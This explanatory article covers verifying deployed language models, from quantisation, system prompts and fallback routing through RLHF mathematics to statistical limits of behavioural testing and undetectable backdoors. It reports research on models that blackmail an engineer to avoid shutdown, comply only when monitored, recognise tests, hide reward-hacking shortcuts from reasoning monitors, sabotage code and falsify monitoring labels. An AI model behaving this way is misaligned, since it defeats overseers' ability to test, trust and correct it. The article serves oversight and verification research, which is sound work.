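# Verifying that deployed AI runs as trained: behavioural tests and hardware checks

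## What training produces and what a deployed system runs

Verifying deployed AI means confirming that an AI system offered as a service runs the model its provider names, computes its answers correctly, and behaves in use as it did in testing. This is a problem because most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. They send text to a company's servers and get text back. The provider is the company that runs the model, and the verifier is whoever checks the company's claims, whether a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

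A language model consists of a program that predicts text and a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer first adjusts the weights until the program predicts ordinary text well, then adjusts them again, often using people's ratings, to make the answers people prefer more likely. The resulting file of weights is called a checkpoint. To get answers from it, a provider has to load it onto hardware, run it (a step called inference), and surround it with software that training did not change.

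### From prompt to answer

When someone types a question into a chat application, the application usually puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions from the provider or the application's developer. It may also add earlier messages or retrieved documents. Software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number.

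Next comes the forward pass. The token numbers enter the model, layer after layer of arithmetic combines them with the weights, and out comes one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The serving software converts them into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the provider or the caller chooses. Take three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leader rises to 87% and the others shrink to 12% and under 2%. At zero the software simply takes the token with the highest logit.

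At any other temperature, the software samples. A random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token whose share of that range contains it. A draw of 0.70 selects the second token at temperature 1 and the first token at temperature 0.5, with identical weights and logits. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each token of the answer. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer. A filter may still block or replace the text before it reaches the user.

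*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a deployed AI service into five layers: the supply of models, the software that runs them, the interface that meters and bills requests, the assembly of the prompt, and the use of the output. When customers use a public application programming interface (API), the provider controls the first three layers. Customers can observe those layers only through the text they receive, the delay, the bill and sometimes a few token probabilities.

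### What the provider adds after training

A deployed system's configuration is everything that can affect its answers. Besides the weights, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes system prompts, retrieval, tools, misuse classifiers, safety filters, inference settings, serving code, hardware and routing. A provider can change any of these without changing the weights file.

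Number format is the least visible of them. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, each of which can take 65,536 values. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so the software scales small groups of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest possible value. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 3.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 14. The rounding also shifts the logits. The token with the highest logit usually stays the same, but tokens with close logits can switch order. Some serving software rounds the weights as it loads the model, so the original file on disk stays unchanged while the hardware computes with different numbers.

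Batching has a smaller effect of the same kind. Providers run many customers' requests through the model together to keep their chips busy, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, the same prompt can produce logits that differ in their last digits. These differences can change which token the model outputs only when candidate tokens are nearly tied.

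A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them with no system prompt and to 99.53% with a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's own chat application, a more than tenfold drop in failures. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that Anthropic graded as appropriate throughout rose from 60% (±14 points) without the prompt to 94% (±7 points) with it. Anthropic used the same weights with and without the prompt, and left out the extra safeguards it applies in production.

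Those safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that read the traffic and flag some of it. Flagged requests can be routed to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy Fable 5. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fallback rate on one programming benchmark was 100%, and that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them.

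Anthropic also sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, according to a footnote quoted by the blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

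The same post draws on the system card's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Under one strong attacker, 64% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. Attacks succeeded only in fallback responses, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses that came from Fable 5.1. The test requests were of a kind likely to trigger the classifiers, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. In its broader behavioural audit, Anthropic measured only minor regressions from fallback, and it notes that the fallback models are also less able to help someone do harm.

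A model's public name therefore does little to determine what runs behind it. OpenAI's older API attaches a string called system_fingerprint to each reply, which OpenAI documents as identifying the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, and collected 69,600 of these strings. The number of different strings per name ranged from 37, for a dated snapshot that users treat as frozen, to 223. No single string accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name. OpenAI has not published exactly what the string encodes, so some of the changes may not have affected any answer.

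### Three questions about one service

Consider an invented case. An auditor tests a checkpoint at 16-bit precision, with the system prompt that the provider plans to use, and finds that it refuses 95% of harmful requests. At launch the provider runs the checkpoint at 4-bit precision with a new system prompt, under the name that appears in the auditor's report. A verifier can now ask:

- The identity question: is the configuration now in service the one that the auditor tested?
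- The execution question: did the machine compute this answer correctly from the configuration in service?
- The conduct question: does that configuration behave acceptably on the inputs it meets in use?

Here the answer to the identity question is no. The answer to the execution question may still be yes, since a server can carry out 4-bit arithmetic without errors. The conduct question remains unanswered, because the new system prompt might offset the effects of the rounding or make them worse.

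Now suppose the provider restores the 16-bit weights and the old prompt, but a software fault mixes stored values from one customer's request into another's. The configuration is right, but the answers are wrong. Once the provider repairs the fault, the service matches the tested one in every respect. Its conduct can still fail even though its identity and execution are correct, because a user may write in a language the auditor never tried and receive instructions that the model should have refused.

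Zhou and colleagues offer a formal condition, service integrity, that covers part of this ground. Let M* be the model the customer contracted for and S the function that actually answers. For every prompt x in a given workload they require

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M*(x) are probability distributions over complete answers, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. A companion condition requires the bill to match the published price. The 4-bit service could satisfy this if its answers stayed close enough to the original's, even though the configuration has changed. The definition also takes M* as the standard, so a service that faithfully reproduces a dangerous model passes.

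### Which test results still apply

The auditor's results still hold for the 16-bit configuration, but the refusal rate does not carry over to the 4-bit service. Facts about how the developer trained the checkpoint do carry over, because rounding does not change the training data or its cutoff date.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quantized models that keep their text quality also keep refusing harmful requests. The study compared 51 combinations of six small models and various number formats. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which accounted for only 11 of the combinations. In the worst case, a Llama model with about a billion weights, the quality score rose by 8 points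 as refusals fell by 68. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, produced no such case in any of the six models, so the number of bits alone does not determine whether this happens. None of the models was larger than the 7-billion class, and AI judges did the grading, so the size of the drop may be quite different in the largest commercial systems.

Other research is more reassuring. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that quantised models kept their original refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with declining a request, and infers that they preserve the safety of the original. Kadadekar also measured that direction and found it almost unchanged in every quantised model examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing, so an unchanged direction is weak evidence that a model still refuses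 as it should. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. Because studies report both harm and improvement, the auditor has to rerun the refusal tests on the 4-bit service.

The new system prompt calls for the same retest. Because the provider changed two things at once, one retest will measure only their joint effect. Scores for general ability probably change less than scores for restraint. In Kadadekar's nine cases, the models still wrote competently after losing much of their restraint. This suggests it is safer to assume that a model can still do something harmful than to assume that it still refuses to.

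### Hashes, signatures and hypothesis tests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore publish the hash of the tested checkpoint, and anyone who later holds a copy can check that it is the same file. A value published in advance for this purpose is called a commitment. Ordinary software security depends on such references. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a firmware audit refers to the hash of the exact program.

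A hash helps less with a hosted model, because the customer has no copy to check. An inspector could hash the file on the provider's disk, but the hash would still match if the server rounded the weights while loading them. The hash would also have to cover the number format, the system prompt and the rest of the configuration, and the inspector would need a way to link it to the machine that produces the answers.

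Digital signatures help tie an answer to the configuration that produced it. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A signed statement that an answer came from a certain configuration can still be false. Whether to trust it depends on who controls the key, so some schemes keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected region meant to keep out even the machine's operator.

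Hypothesis tests use behaviour instead. The verifier assumes that nothing has changed, then calculates how likely results at least as extreme as the new ones would be. If the tested configuration fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests, a fresh sample of 100 should contain about five failures. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, and many verifiers would take that as evidence of a change. If refusals fell by 12 percentage points, the smallest fall among Kadadekar's nine cases, nearly every sample of 100 would contain at least ten failures. A one-point fall usually would not produce that many. A test that finds no difference therefore does not rule out small changes, or large ones on prompts outside the sample.

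### Behaviour or the machine

Whether observing behaviour is enough for oversight is disputed. One argument for relying on it is that harm comes from what a system does, so a configuration change that leaves its behaviour intact may not matter to anyone. Another is that outsiders can observe behaviour without permission. By contrast, among the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own.

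The case for checking hardware starts with the risk that a provider will cheat on behavioural tests. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who knows a verifier's probes can tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. They suggest keeping some probes private and changing them over time, but they regard only attestation, a report of the running configuration signed with a hardware-held key, as strong enough against deliberate concealment. Attestation needs the provider's participation, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It also doesn't show whether the model behaves acceptably, since an accurate attestation can describe a 4-bit model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Ristea and Mavroudis would use attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and outside probing to catch drift between audits. How much an overseer can verify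 from behaviour alone depends on how well the sampled prompts represent the rest and whether the provider can tell which prompts are tests.

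## How human feedback shapes a model's outputs

Most of the refusals an auditor counts come from the later part of training, where the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A verifier can use RLHF's compact mathematical description to work out what the training changes and what it leaves undetermined.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. In the first, the developer takes a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it on examples of good answers. In the second, this model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. The developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. In the third, the developer adjusts the language model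 so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

Developers use comparisons because judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairs per prompt.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices. For answers a and b to the same prompt,

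P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points raises this to 88%. The developer trains the reward model by minimising a loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

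The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other answer, and about 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points below.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. A reward of 2 therefore means only that people would probably choose that answer over one with a reward of 0, not that it is safe. People's choices are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. People can also reward the wrong thing. For example, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users.

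### The objective and its optimum

The developer could simply train the language model to earn the highest possible reward. But as Korbak and colleagues point out, the ideal solution to that problem is a model that gives only the top-scoring answer, and in practice such training makes text less fluent and more repetitive. The reward model is also less accurate on text unlike the samples it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

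maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. E stands for the average over training prompts and over answers that the model itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it equals

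KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers the old one rarely gave. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

A few lines of algebra give the best possible π. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

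Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The quantities in square brackets don't usually sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

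Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π = π*. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *FestDPO* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls the result a reward-tilted distribution. Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewrites the reward in terms of π and π_ref and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In theory, it has the same optimum as training with a reward model.

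### A worked example

Suppose the starting model complies with a certain harmful request with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. The reward model assigns a reward of 0 to compliance and 2 to refusal. At β = 1, compliance has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and refusal has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for compliance and 0.45 for refusal.

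| β | exp(2/β) | Probability of compliance | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 0.00000002 | almost 1 |

At β = 1, the penalty keeps the trained model complying more often than it refuses, although people clearly prefer the refusal. A model that always refused would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.2, and the optimum scores 0.49.

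The deployed model's behaviour also depends on the sampling settings. If each answer were a single token and the temperature were zero, the β = 1 model would comply every time, as it would have before training, while the β = 0.5 model would refuse every time.

Compliance keeps some probability in every row. A finite reward multiplies the odds between two answers by a finite number, so any answer that the starting model could give remains possible. If a harmful answer has a starting probability of 1% and a reward five points below the alternative, its probability at β = 1 falls to about 1 in 15,000, or roughly 70 such answers in a million similar requests. Korbak and colleagues explain, using the example of curse words, that the developer has to multiply an answer's probability by zero to forbid it outright. A filter that discards the answer and samples again does this, but only for the answers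 it catches.

Real training only approximates π*, because the weights may be unable to represent it and developers stop after a limited number of steps. A verifier therefore has to measure the finished model's probabilities instead of taking them from the formula.

### What the reward leaves open

A model's score on the training objective depends only on the probabilities it gives to answers to the training prompts. Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities on those prompts get the same score, even if they compute their answers differently or behave differently on other prompts. For example, if all the harmful requests in training are in English, a model that refuses harmful requests in every language would earn the same reward as one that refuses them only in English.

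Several experiments have produced differences of this kind. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned from prompts in different styles to behave safely in test-like contexts and unsafely elsewhere. In *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), every rewarded episode was monitored, so "comply always" and "comply when watched" earned the same reward, and models with certain implanted traits learned to comply only when watched. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning, the training meant to instil good conduct, could adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents earlier.

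Sampling also limits what the feedback covers, because the reward model scores only the answers that the language model produces during training. If the language model gives a particular harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt with probability 1 in 15,000, a run that samples 1,000 answers to such prompts has about a 94% chance of never producing it. In that case the reward doesn't directly affect the harmful answer's probability, though training on other answers may still change it.

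A verifier could therefore use a complete and accurate training record to learn how the developer made a checkpoint and which behaviour the developer encouraged on which prompts. The record would provide some evidence on the conduct question but none on the identity or execution questions, because training ends before the provider chooses which model to load and the hardware computes the answers.

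Newer methods change where the reward comes from. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, and people write guidance such as a rubric or a list of principles. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents these methods as extensions of RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. The same limits apply, because the reward still depends on sampled outputs. A program that checks the answer to a sum gives the same reward whether the model calculated the answer or had memorised it.

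Some training runs leave out the KL penalty. The ideal model would then give zero probability to lower-scoring answers, but only on the training prompts, and actual runs stop before reaching that ideal.

### Training on near-copies of a test

Experiments are needed to find out how a model behaves on other prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents and could use tools. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training at the time had consisted of chat conversations without tools.

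Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the problem was mostly a gap in training. In situations the training hadn't covered, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AI. Two observations support this explanation. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused it. The models also misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

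Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation much like the ones in the test and did not give in, then trained the model on them. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model's scores were poorly calibrated for these situations.

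Training worked better when the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values and ethics. The rate of misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But the models did not improve on a broader set of automated audits, which covered situations unlike the training scenarios. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this type. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

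The blackmail score alone would have misled a verifier. Once a developer trains a model on near-copies of a test, a good result mainly confirms that the training worked on those cases. Kutasov and colleagues call this practice risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written examples, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

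### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Rewards can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour more than they change the behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

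Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the training run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the open mentions would have concluded that hacking was declining.

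The RLHF formula predicts a change in this direction. If two responses take the same shortcut and earn the same reward for the result, but only one mentions the shortcut and incurs the penalty, training shifts probability towards the other. In Google's run, the odds of not mentioning the shortcut, relative to mentioning it, rose about 4.5-fold. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a penalty of only 1.5β would produce a shift of that size.

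In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google measured this in a small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Even at the end, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained informative. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

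### The case that good training generalises

Many researchers would argue that training also shapes behaviour on prompts it doesn't use. A network applies the same weights to every prompt, so a change made for one affects others, and a general rule may be easier to learn than a long list of cases. On this view, narrow data causes narrow transfer, and developers can correct this by training on varied material that explains why some actions are better than others.

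Kutasov and colleagues provide much of the evidence. In their most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation itself, so these conversations are quite unlike the blackmail test. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the broader audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times the rate with that step included.

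They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat training also slightly improved results on the agent tests.

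Other work suggests that the reward is only part of what shapes a model. Li and colleagues substantially reduced agentic misalignment by having models read documents about their intended values before fine-tuning. They found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values, so inspecting only the last stage of training may not be enough, but developers can use earlier training to influence what the model learns from that stage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this finding to other model families.

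The evidence strongly suggests that feedback and related training teach more than isolated responses, but it gives a verifier much less reason to assume good behaviour in new situations. A blackmail rate of 19% is still high, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage it. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations designed to bring out misbehaviour in frontier models from six developers, and its summary describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. The company's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

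No established method predicts how widely the effects of a given round of training will generalise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, which the researchers have tested on several training pipelines. For now, developers run more tests to learn how well their training has generalised. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee safety in situations the tests leave out. A model that can tell a test from real use could also score 0% and then behave differently once deployed.

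## Theory: what tests of outputs can prove

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests is behavioural evidence, because it comes only from the model's inputs and outputs. Statistics and cryptography limit what such evidence can prove, even when the verifier runs the tests without mistakes.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all requests, and a verifier sends it n requests chosen independently at random. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the verifier rules out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

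p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the same relation from the tester's side. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of meeting a failure of frequency ε, a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε independent tests, or about 3/ε when η is 5%.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so a service that handles a billion requests could produce anywhere from zero to a million failures. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would have no failures. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

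Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. Testers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), safety-critical events are so rare in traffic that a meaningful evaluation would take billions of miles, which is impractical even in simulation. The study instead tests cars in predefined scenarios of varying risk, much like a driving test. Choosing risky scenarios uncovers failures sooner, but testers can calculate the failure rate on the road only if they also know how often each scenario occurs there.

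The n in the formula counts independent tests. If the 3,000 prompts are variations on 100 templates, and the model treats every variation of a template alike, the verifier has only 100 independent tests and a bound of 3%. With 3,000 independent tests, a grader who overlooks half of all failures doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### When tests and real use differ

The bound applies to a live service only if the verifier draws tests from the same mix of requests as real use and the system treats tests and real requests alike. Even if neither condition holds, one harmful answer in a test proves that the system can give it.

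Srivastava shows what happens when the tests are not representative, using the example of a self-driving car and snow. Say that snow falls on one in 100,000 test drives but on a fifth of one customer's trips. One car handles snow safely and another fails in it every time. Over 3,000 test drives there is a 97% chance of no snow at all, and in that case the two cars have identical records. Their failure rates for this customer are 0% and 20%, and no estimate based on the record can be close to both. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse case is at least

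(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where m is the number of tests, ε and δ are the shares of tests and of real use that contain the dangerous condition, and L is the difference it makes to the average loss. With L equal to 1, as it is for these cars, the error is nearly five percentage points. The tester would need about 300,000 random drives to have a 95% chance of meeting snow. A tester who thinks of snow can of course go and look for it, so this limit is most serious for conditions that nobody has thought of.

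The other premise fails if a model can detect that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a model whose actions depend on the conversation and on some signal that correlates, even imperfectly, with testing, such as the structure of the prompts. Passing a finite set of tests then shows only that the model belongs to a class of policies that behave well under those tests but may act differently elsewhere. This is true whether the model behaves well strategically or has overfitted to test-like prompts, because both produce the same test results. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply reliably when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal was only implicit.

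A model that recognises only some tests weakens the bound but does not remove it. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on all of those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests are informative and the bound rises to 1%. This assumes that those 300 resemble real use, and the verifier rarely knows the recognition rate. Santos-Grueiro's result is conditional in the same way. Even given that result, tests are useful because they find violations and bound how often a system fails under the conditions tested.

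### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test of outputs. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side by telling customers how to alter a few insignificant digits of an application.

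Their construction uses digital signatures, and the argument has four steps:

1. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, which it checks with a public key.
2. If the signature is valid, the check takes over and sets the output. Otherwise the classifier answers as it normally would.
3. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for others.
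4. Anyone who found an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier disagreed would therefore have forged a signature.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate these functions easily but cannot feasibly reverse them, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also covers only efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. A tester with unlimited time could try every signature. But in a scheme where a random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128, a tester making a billion guesses a second for the present age of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of success.

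This does not contradict the 3/n bound. Valid signatures almost never occur in ordinary loan applications, so the failure rate on those applications is close to zero. But the bound covers only average behaviour, and it does not protect against someone who knows which applications cause failures. The company's paying customers do not choose their applications at random, and every one of them gets a loan.

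Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but is left unchanged by gradient descent, the standard training method. If a bank fine-tuned such a classifier, the backdoor would remain. The theorem proves that such backdoors are possible, but it is not evidence that any provider has planted one.

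### What access to the weights changes

The result is much narrower for an inspector who has the weights. The signature construction does not disguise the check, so the inspector might notice it but still could not work out an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues did find backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. In one version, distinguishing this distribution from true randomness would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie much post-quantum cryptography. A second version relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse signal in noisy data. Both backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version because the trigger is the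 same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it.

Developers normally train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the work to a restricted class of deep networks, again with a random first layer that stays fixed. They also describe a 2024 construction that extends to language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use.

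### Defences against hidden triggers

Whether a defender can find a backdoor depends heavily on how the attacker installed it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only plant labelled examples in the training data, including the preference comparisons used in RLHF. The attack works only if the model learns from those examples a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

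Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and defender equal budgets. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, but much less so about a dishonest provider, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not provide them.

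Another approach is to catch the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defender who has the whole model and must judge whether one particular input is a trigger. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger chosen at random. Suppose the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The defender can then learn a fresh copy from random inputs, which will almost never include the trigger, and check whether the copy agrees with the model on the suspicious input. The paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of polynomial size.

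The paper studies backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training, and notes two differences. Defence against backdoors was possible because the attacker had to cope with a random trigger, and that restriction is absent here. On the other hand, an overseer may have the full training record, which could make the trigger easier to find.

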